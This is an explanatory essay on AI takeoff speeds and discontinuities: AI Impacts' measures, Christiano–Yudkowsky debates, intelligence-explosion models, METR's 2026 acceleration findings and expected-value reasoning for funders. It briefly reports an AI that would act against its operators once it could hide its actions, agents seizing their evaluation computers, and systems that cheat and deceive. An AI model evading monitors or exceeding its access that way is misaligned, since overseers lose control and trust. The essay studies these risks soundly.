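# Should the possibility of a major AI discontinuity shape priorities even if it is not the mainline forecast?

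## What would a major AI discontinuity be?

A major AI discontinuity would be a sudden jump in what artificial intelligence can do, large enough to equal many years of progress at the earlier pace. Many forecasters instead expect a gradual scenario, in which powerful AI arrives over years and weaker systems come first, failing in ways that people can see and learn from. Many of the same forecasters still give some probability to an abrupt transition, in which AI becomes far more capable too fast for institutions to respond while it is happening. They often disagree less about the forecast itself than about how much weight researchers, funders, companies and governments should give that smaller probability when setting priorities.

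People in this debate use "discontinuity", "fast takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" almost interchangeably, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from that.

### Measuring a jump

The most exact definition comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for precedents. It measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the old trend the progress arrived. The calculation divides the increase since the last known value by the previous annual rate of increase, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. The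 group calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years "moderate" and anything above that "large".

The subtraction at the end keeps a jump from counting as a discontinuity when it only brings a measure back to its trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stays flat for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once.

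This method requires two judgement calls that matter for AI, one of which is what to measure. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy released per weight of explosive. It found no clear progress in explosive power per unit of cost, though it calls its evidence on cost weak. Two people in 1945 could therefore have disagreed about whether the bomb was a discontinuity because one measured by weight and the other by cost.

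The size of a discontinuity also depends on the growth curve one expects. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous nineteenth-century civilian steamship, was roughly 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, that is, by a constant percentage each year. If one expects hyperbolic growth, where the percentage itself keeps rising, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Some people think AI is on a hyperbolic path, and they will find few discontinuities in a history where others see many.

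### A jump, an acceleration and a surprise

If a measure of AI ability has been rising by one unit a year and then gains ten units in a month, that is a discontinuity of about ten years.

Suppose a second measure also starts at one unit a year but speeds up smoothly until it gains three units in a single year. This isn't a discontinuity, because even against the original pace, the fastest year puts the measure only two years ahead of schedule, and anyone drawing the trend would have bent the line upwards well before then. But if a regulator needs two years to write a rule, systems improving at three units a year will have made six years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the rule takes effect. If the rule was supposed to prevent something serious, this could be an abrupt transition without a discontinuity.

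An intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and compresses years of AI progress into months or less, is hard to classify. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) argues that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before. It adds that if growth became fast enough soon enough, people living through it would hardly notice the difference between the loop and a discontinuity.

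The shape of the AI progress curve can differ from how people experience that progress. The blog post *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* separates a jump off the curve from a steep curve and from a short stretch of clock time. It then asks whether anyone will see powerful AI coming and, if so, whether there will be time to act, which is what a decision-maker would want to know. The answers do not follow neatly from the shape of the curve. A sudden jump might alert people, though perhaps too late to be useful. Slow, smooth progress might let people get used to each change and miss the cumulative effect. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, therefore seems a little too quick to treat continuity as a measure of "surprise". That may be right for a forecaster who watches the curve every week, but a parliament does not watch it that closely and can be unprepared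 even when the curve is perfectly predictable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, for many years the best-known defender of the abrupt view, takes this further in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a written debate. He argues that the world can change abruptly even though some step in the process can always be called continuous. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical. His more interesting example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it does nothing, because it expects to be caught. If it can hide everything, it acts. Growth of a few per cent in the underlying ability may therefore be enough for the AI to start acting against its operators.

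Yudkowsky offers this as a counterexample to the inference from "there were slightly worse systems beforehand" to "there were slightly smaller effects beforehand". It does not make an abrupt transition likely, and he does not claim that it proves one is. But the counterexample works, and it is the reason to keep "abrupt transition" as the wider term, which covers both a discontinuity in the strict sense and a smooth acceleration too fast for anyone's procedures to keep up with.

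### How fast is a "slow" takeoff?

Earlier writers discussed takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is hard to tell when AI has reached either level, so later writers have looked for something they could observe from outside.

The most influential attempt at a definition is in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). It calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must be over before that one year begins, because any four years that contain a one-year doubling will also show a doubling, which would make the test uninformative.

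Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and the definition allows the one-year doubling to follow immediately, so world output could quadruple in five years in a takeoff that counts as slow. In Christiano's fast alternative, growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% a year without passing through 30%. He expects AI that is "merely very powerful" to come years before AI that is incredibly powerful. He argues that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because the weaker systems already matter a great deal. Yudkowsky objects that this is "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, which the two camps may date differently.

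Other descriptions of the gradual view involve change that is just as fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years.

World output may lag behind AI progress, which limits its use as a measure of discontinuity. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves steadily but the rest of the economy carries on as before, so growth barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything. That scenario would fail Christiano's test even though the technology never jumped. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the very end because regulation and reluctance will keep earlier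 AI from being adopted widely enough to affect output.

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to look at physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, the answer soon reaches centuries. On the slow view, it still takes only a matter of years to reach a world that nobody today would recognise. She suspects that many people who are unworried about AI expect no takeoff at all. The distinction is useful because someone who hears "gradual" may well picture a world without takeoff, in which ordinary institutions have decades to adjust, and that is not what Christiano was describing.

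### Where the disagreement came from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied both the word "explosion" and the mechanism behind it. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. Good (1966), in an essay that later writers usually date to 1965, made the argument explicit. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The argument covers what happens once such a machine exists, but not how suddenly the world gets to that point, which is the subject of the later dispute.

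In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog how AI would develop. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or longer. Yudkowsky thought that once an AI could rewrite its own algorithms, the process would either fizzle out or accelerate rapidly. He considered gentle, steady growth the least likely result because it would require a precisely tuned feedback loop.

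Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then brought the sudden version to a much wider audience. According to Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, a discontinuous jump in the abilities of one AI system was crucial to the book's argument, but by the end of the 2010s prominent researchers were making the case for AI risk without it. Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that humans could also lose control of the future to misaligned AI gradually, without such a jump.

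How large was this shift? The post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argues, I think persuasively,

 that it was smaller than it looked. Both camps agreed that progress would be very fast once AI matched humans across the board. They disagreed about the stretch before that point: whether AI would already be speeding up its own development by a modest amount, then a larger one, or whether that ability would switch on at some threshold. Confidence in the threshold had fallen since Yudkowsky argued for it in 2008, while the expectation of great speed at the end survived.

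### Two questions that sound like one

A mainline forecast is the course of events a forecaster thinks most likely, and a tail scenario is one they think unlikely but do not rule out. Both terms are relative to the forecaster. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky's mainline was that world output grows at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, so for him the gradual scenario was the tail. For Christiano in 2018, the gradual scenario was the mainline and the abrupt one was the tail. As of late 2026, researchers still dispute whether an abrupt transition belongs in the tail.

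Adopting the gradual scenario as the mainline forecast does not settle what to work on. The likelihood of a discontinuity matters, but a planner needs to know other things too. AI Impacts comes close to treating likelihood as enough to set priorities when it says that the importance of planning for certain outcomes, such as one party gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, depends on how likely a discontinuity is.

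These planners control different resources. Researchers choose which problems to spend years of their careers on. Funders allocate money. AI companies split staff and computing power between making systems more capable and making them safer, and they decide when to release them. Governments write rules and have limited political attention. None of them has to stake everything on one scenario. They usually have to decide where the next grant, hire or month of legislative time should go.

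The standard tool for that decision is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Leverage is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if a particular scenario occurs. As an invented example, suppose a funder with one more grant to make gives the gradual scenario a probability of 80% and an abrupt transition 20%, and the grant can help in only one of them. Work on the gradual scenario would do one unit of good if that scenario occurred, because many people are already working on it. Work on the abrupt transition would do six units if it occurred, because hardly anyone is working on it. The expected values are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the grant should go to work on the abrupt transition, even though the funder thinks it is less likely.

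If the six were a three, the second figure would fall to 0.6 and the grant should go the other way, even though the forecast is the same. The decision therefore depends heavily on the leverage figures, which are harder to estimate than they look. Some researchers, for instance, argue that early work counts for more if the transition is fast.

Effort of this kind is a hedge against a scenario one does not expect, meant to limit the loss if it happens. Homeowners likewise buy fire insurance without predicting a fire. Making one hedging grant does not commit the funder to a second. As more money and people move to the abrupt scenario, the easiest and most valuable work there gets done, the figure of six falls towards three, and at some point the next grant should go to the mainline again.

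## How likely is an abrupt transition?

The funder in that example gave an abrupt transition a 20% chance to make the arithmetic easy. A less arbitrary figure can come from the history of technology, models of AI research, measurements from inside AI companies, or the judgement of forecasters. These sources give different results, partly because the historical record mostly concerns strict discontinuities, while the models and measurements mostly concern acceleration.

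### The historical record

AI Impacts searched for past jumps in progress to use their frequency as a baseline for AI, to be raised or lowered by evidence about AI itself. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported on 37 trends, such as the longest bridge span and the fastest way to get a short message across the Atlantic. Ten events each put at least one measure more than a century ahead of an earlier trend that was clear enough for Grace to call the jump "robust". Another five jumps were robust but smaller, at between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events departed from her best guess at the trend by ten years or more, but the earlier records were too unclear to make these departures very remarkable.

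By the measures she lists, at least ten of the 37 trends, a little over a quarter, had a large robust jump at some point. This fraction isn't the chance that AI will jump, because AI Impacts (2015) picked trends that it thought might contain large discontinuities and offers the frequency only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The fraction also counts jumps over each trend's whole record, which for building heights runs to thousands of years, whereas most planners care about the next decade or two. If the records averaged 200 years each (an invented figure), ten jumps in 7,400 years of records would be one every 740 years, or a chance of about 1.4% per decade for any one trend.

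AI might be more prone to jumps than the average trend, and individual cases give some idea of when jumps happen. In 1919 Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The first intercontinental missile produced a jump in much the same way, and she points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have anticipated it.

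Something similar could plausibly happen with AI. A system that can do most of a research project but always gets stuck somewhere may contribute little until it can finish, and then contribute a great deal. This is a reason to put the chance of a jump in AI's effects above the historical rate.

Nuclear weapons are a less helpful precedent for people who expect a jump. Grace lists several features that could explain why they were so far off trend: a newly discovered physical phenomenon, a chain reaction that needs a critical mass, enormous investment, and the fact that physicists understood the possibility only after it was worth pursuing on a huge scale. AI has the investment and may have something like the critical mass. But researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the 1950s, so it is harder to see how a large, cheap improvement could have gone unnoticed for so long.

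In several cases the jump was also the start of a faster trend. Superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough) had worked only below about 30 kelvin. A new family of materials reached over 90 kelvin in 1987 and around 125 by 1988. Grace thinks the new technology brought "a new rate of progress" more than a jump. A change in rate is closer to what people now expect from AI that does AI research.

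### Modelling an intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start at the point where AI can do all the work of AI researchers. In their example, a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They hold computing power constant and ask how fast software alone would improve. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data and every other source of progress except more computing power. Better software supplies more research labour, which then produces better software.

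Their answer depends mainly on three inputs. One is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research. They allow for 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They assume software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling would take about 11 days.

After the initial speed-up, the pace of progress depends on the returns to further research, which Davidson and Houlden call *r*. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but the AI looking for them also gets better. Each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *p* measures how much extra labour still helps when many researchers work in parallel and share a fixed supply of computing power. Doublings get faster if *r* is above one and slower if it is below one. With an illustrative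 *p* of 0.3, an *r* of 1.2 makes each doubling about 3% shorter than the last, while an *r* of 0.4 makes it about 37% longer. Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give a 60% chance that progress at first accelerates.

The remaining input is the distance to the limits of what software can do with a given amount of computing power. They guess that between 6 and 16 further tenfold improvements are possible, which they equate to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. In the model, *r* falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, their median value, it drops below one after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress then decelerates. In that case, the "explosion" is a large one-off speed-up followed by a short period of acceleration.

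They ran the model many times with different inputs and found about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%. They think thirty years of progress in one year would need either implausibly large efficiency gains or a major change in how people build AI.

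The inputs to these estimates are largely guesses, and the results seem to depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and fitting in ten years requires twenty times. They spread the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32. That assumption alone puts about 60% of the probability above six and 17% above twenty, which almost exactly matches their results. The other inputs raise the speed-up in some runs and lower it in others, and these effects appear to nearly cancel out.

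The evidence for the speed-up is thin, and it comes from researchers imagining a situation that none of them had experienced. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would accelerate by a factor of between 2 and 20. Their average was 5, which implies a factor of 10 for software. When the same survey asked about each source of speed-up separately, the answers implied a factor of 28. Another estimate, of 21, is based on interviews in which researchers guessed that they would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power.

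Davidson and Houlden concede most of this. They warn of "garbage in, garbage out", say that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers", and let readers enter their own values on a website. They defend only the broad finding that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and possibly more than ten times. The finding also holds in a version of the model where automation arrives gradually. Holding computing power constant makes the estimate cautious, since companies would probably keep buying chips, but assuming that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or legal makes it less so.

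The 60% applies only if AI fully automates AI research, so the overall probability must be lower. Almost everything in this model is also fast acceleration rather than a strict jump. Even the extreme case, ten years of progress in one year, is a discontinuity of nine years by AI Impacts' measure, just short of "moderate".

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known academic case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He considers the prediction of sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence extraordinary and argues that its defenders have not given enough evidence for it. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping computer chips on their historical trend takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Any process that depends on several inputs can also stall if one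 of them fails to improve. And in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

Davidson and Houlden's model already includes ideas getting harder to find, as the reason *r* might be below one. Chip research needed ever more people because the chips did not do the research. If AI supplies its own researchers, Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that their number and quality will grow fast enough to offset the difficulty. Thorstad could reasonably say that the median estimate of *r*, 1.2, is too close to one and too uncertain to support much confidence.

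His argument about bottlenecks is a stronger objection. The model assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power, though with diminishing returns. If AI researchers need large experiments to learn whether an idea works, adding more researchers beyond some point achieves nothing, and the speed-up could stop well short of eight. Davidson and Houlden call this assumption important. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last for more than one tenfold improvement in algorithms.

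The argument about linear gains has less force against claims that measure AI progress in years at the old rate. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective computing power used to take a year, and three now arrive in one year. If each still brings the same gain in chess, that year brings three years of progress at the old rate. Thorstad argues against the stronger claim that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it is far beyond ours. Even if he is right, AI progress could still be very fast for a few years.

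### What changed in 2026

Until recently, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research came from surveys and thought experiments. Then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It found that the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

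That is two years of progress in one, which is a one-year discontinuity by AI Impacts' formula. The cause of this acceleration matters, as does whether it will continue. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build the models) did not explain it, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on this guess AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

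The finding also bears on Davidson and Houlden's most important guess, that full automation would make software improve 2 to 32 times as fast. If software supplied half of earlier progress and growth in computing power has not sped up, software must now be improving about three times as fast as before for the overall pace of progress to have doubled. That is already within their range, though Anthropic has not reached full automation. The baselines differ and AI did not cause all of the increase, but the bottom of their range now looks low.

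There are good reasons for caution about METR's figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions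 but added that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are higher. Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every model implied that a researcher's effective output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If individuals have gained far more than the company has, something other than labour is probably limiting progress, as Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks would predict. The staff may also be wrong about how much the tools help them.

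None of this settles whether the loop can sustain itself, because a company that adopts a much better tool will speed up once even if *r* is well below one. To estimate *r*, one would have to see whether successive improvements keep arriving faster as AI does more of the research. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and says it is not confident.

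Anthropic's own automation index rose faster. According to figures the company published in September 2026, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. However, Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and the work Claude does not yet lead is likely harder.

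In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that measures of this kind mislead people about how close full automation is. He looks at data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work, where tasks are messier than in benchmarks. The tasks AI can complete there are far shorter than the forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the trend in METR's benchmark would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. But a company can't hand all its research to AI until AI can do the messy parts, and Naam's evidence is more relevant to whether it can.

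Public benchmarks give mixed evidence of abrupt progress. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training, the best leading model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But on the general index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra. That is about 16 points a year, roughly in line with the recent trend of 14 or 15. The score on a single benchmark can barely move through years of improvement, then jump once a system can finish the task. Averaging over many tests smooths out these jumps.

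Epoch's steady line and METR's doubling can both be correct. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, and Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one step up. Anthropic may also be gaining on its competitors, which would make its own index rise faster without speeding up the frontier as a whole.

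### What forecasters think

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. These forecasts predate METR's report and use a demanding definition of AGI, and the institute suspects that its median expert is underestimating progress. They also cover only when AGI will arrive, so someone who expects it in 2050 could still expect the final stage of development to take six months.

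The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about an intelligence explosion in that year, is at the other end of the range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. METR's report was the main reason for the change. An earlier revision had moved the group's dates later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* describes the group pushing fully autonomous programming back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Swings this large suggest that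 nobody should rely heavily on the current forecast, even though it is sensible to revise forecasts in response to new evidence.

Mowshowitz, who is himself worried about AI, thinks they have gone somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance by 2027 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and 50% by 2034. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, since nobody knows whether it would fizzle out or "go vertical" when there is far more research talent than computing power.

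Paul Christiano's view deserves more attention than most because he wrote the standard statement of the gradual position. In three public lectures in November 2026, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano's own phrase was "a reasonable chance" of systems much better than humans at almost everything. He also said in the lectures that there is no model or set of past cases from which to derive such numbers, and that any figure is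 somebody's opinion.

Part of his argument, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), is that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than there had been in the whole previous decade. If literally true, this would be a discontinuity of about ten years in one field, though mathematics has no agreed unit of progress and the comparison is his own. He asks what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but says that it also attracts far more investment.

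Christiano does not seem to have given up on gradualism, at least as far as continuity is concerned. He describes research speeding up, with systems that cheat and deceive in increasingly serious ways before anything irreversible happens. He thinks that an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, without the last few steps. This fits the gradual view, which predicted that weaker systems would fail visibly before stronger ones arrived. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

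He now expects it sooner and thinks there will be less time to react. His 2018 test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, and the world economy is growing far too slowly to pass it. If AI far better than humans arrives by the end of 2027 and output then doubles within a year, the takeoff will be fast by his own definition. He may well have been right about the shape of the curve and still now give substantial probability to an outcome he once thought unlikely.

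### Putting numbers on it

The chance of a discontinuity worth a century or more of progress in general AI ability seems to be a few per cent over the next decade. The historical rate is nearer 1%, but thresholds and heavy investment are reasons for a somewhat higher estimate. The best guide to the chance of a jump of about ten years is Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 20%, which applies only if AI fully automates AI research. Even someone who thinks full automation is 90% likely would therefore put the chance of such a jump at 18%.

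Fast acceleration is more likely, and people disagree about it much more. If it means three years of progress in one, its probability is the chance that AI fully automates AI research, multiplied by the chance that this automation produces such a year. Davidson and Houlden put the second chance at 60%. Someone persuaded by the argument about bottlenecks might put it at 20%, an illustrative figure that Thorstad does not give.

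| Chance of full automation within ten years | Overall chance if 20% of such cases bring three years of progress in one | Overall chance if 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 18% | 54% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates, taken at face value, fit near the top row, and the AI Futures Project's views fit near the bottom. All of these figures assume that companies and governments do not deliberately slow down. They also leave out the kind of abrupt change Yudkowsky described, in which a small gain in ability is enough for an AI to start acting against its operators.

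An abrupt transition is therefore still a tail scenario for the typical expert on that panel, and for anyone who finds Thorstad or Naam convincing. For the AI Futures Project, it is the mainline forecast. Christiano's estimate of one in three, for a single year, is below even odds but far too high to call a tail. After METR's findings, a probability much below 5% for fast acceleration over the next decade is hard to defend. A probability much above 50% is also harder to defend than the most confident forecasts suggest.

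## How do probability, stakes and leverage combine?

A funder who puts the chance of fast acceleration between 5% and 50% still can't decide from that range alone where the next grant should go. The funder in the opening example backed the less likely scenario because a grant there would do six times as much good, but that figure was invented. The main argument that a grant really would do more good there is that few other people will have time to help if the transition is abrupt.

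### Why work on the less likely scenario?

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether a fast or slow AI takeoff would be better and what this meant for people working on AI safety. They counted a takeoff as fast if it lasted months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasted years or decades.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well, mainly because people would do much more safety work. Researchers would have a better idea of the kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. The rest of society would also see the danger coming, so safety work might get support at least as broad as work on climate change does, and there might be perhaps hundreds of times as much of it as anyone had done before. Competitors would also have time to catch up with the leading developer,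 so less would depend on one system behaving well, although Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether having many powerful AI developers would be good overall.

They concluded that safety researchers should hope for a slow takeoff but generally prepare for a fast one. If takeoff is fast, research done today could be a noticeable share of all the safety work ever done, and extra work achieves more when the total is small. If takeoff is slow, today's research will be a tiny part of the eventual total, and most of the rest will come from people who know more.

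This argument can hold even if a fast takeoff is unlikely, but it assumes that most of the safety work in a slow takeoff would come later. That depends on when people start to worry. If several years of visible failures and public concern come before an abrupt transition, much of that later work will already be done when the transition begins, and today's research will be a smaller share of the total.

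Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a researcher choosing a technical problem can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but that someone choosing a strategy can't, because the choice of strategy may change how likely a fast takeoff is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an abrupt transition has a 20% probability and would go well half the time, while a gradual one would go well 80% of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 74%. A technical project that raises the chance of success in an abrupt transition from 50% to 55% adds 1 percentage point. A policy that lowers the probability of an abrupt transition from 20% to 15% adds 1.5 points. Someone who assumed that the transition would be abrupt would value the project at 5 points and the policy at zero, and would choose the project even though the policy adds more.

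Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example was AI modelled closely on the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand and control, so people who expected a fast takeoff had argued against building it. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff seemed so much better that safety researchers should perhaps prefer the brain-like approach. They also worried that warnings about the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it. AI companies now face the same issue when they decide how much of their research to hand over to AI, because that decision helps determine how fast the takeoff will be.

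### Who else will do the work?

Tobias Baumann, who leans towards a gradual transition, reached similar conclusions about when technical work is valuable. In *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), he thought technical safety research compared more favourably with alternatives such as policy work and promoting altruistic values if the main danger was losing control of AI, if others would not do enough of the research anyway, and if researchers had a fairly clear idea of what advanced AI would look like.

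A fast takeoff makes the first two conditions more likely. It comes with a higher risk of losing control and could quickly leave humans "out of the loop", with little chance to fix problems by non-technical means. If the takeoff is slow, AI failures will become costly while the systems are still fairly weak, and customers or regulators will force companies to make them safer. Baumann expected governments and large companies would then spend far more than the small community already worried about AI.

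He expected a slow takeoff, a long wait for advanced AI, and AI that was spread through the economy instead of acting as a single agent. This made him mildly sceptical that technical work on control was the best way to influence AI. He still considered such work a viable option, partly because he might be wrong.

However, gradual change may also be harder to steer. Baumann compared it to industrialisation, which nobody could easily have redirected by working on the technology. If that comparison is right, each piece of work on the gradual scenario may achieve less, even apart from the competition with everyone else's efforts.

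In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that if takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so people already worried about it will do most of the research. They can choose a technical problem and try to solve it. If takeoff is slow, he argues, the companies building powerful AI will run into many of the same problems and work on them for commercial reasons, so people who start early have to predict what those companies will miss.

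His example is using AI systems to help evaluate newer ones. He once saw this as a proposal that safety researchers needed to develop. He later decided that companies would obviously do a simple version anyway, because they would already be using AI to answer their other questions.

Even if many people are working on the gradual scenario, nearly all of them may be working on the same problems. A problem that no company has a commercial reason to solve could be as neglected in a gradual transition as any problem in an abrupt one. Funders comparing two projects should therefore estimate how much work others will do on each problem, and use the total for the whole scenario only when they know nothing more specific.

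### Putting it into a formula

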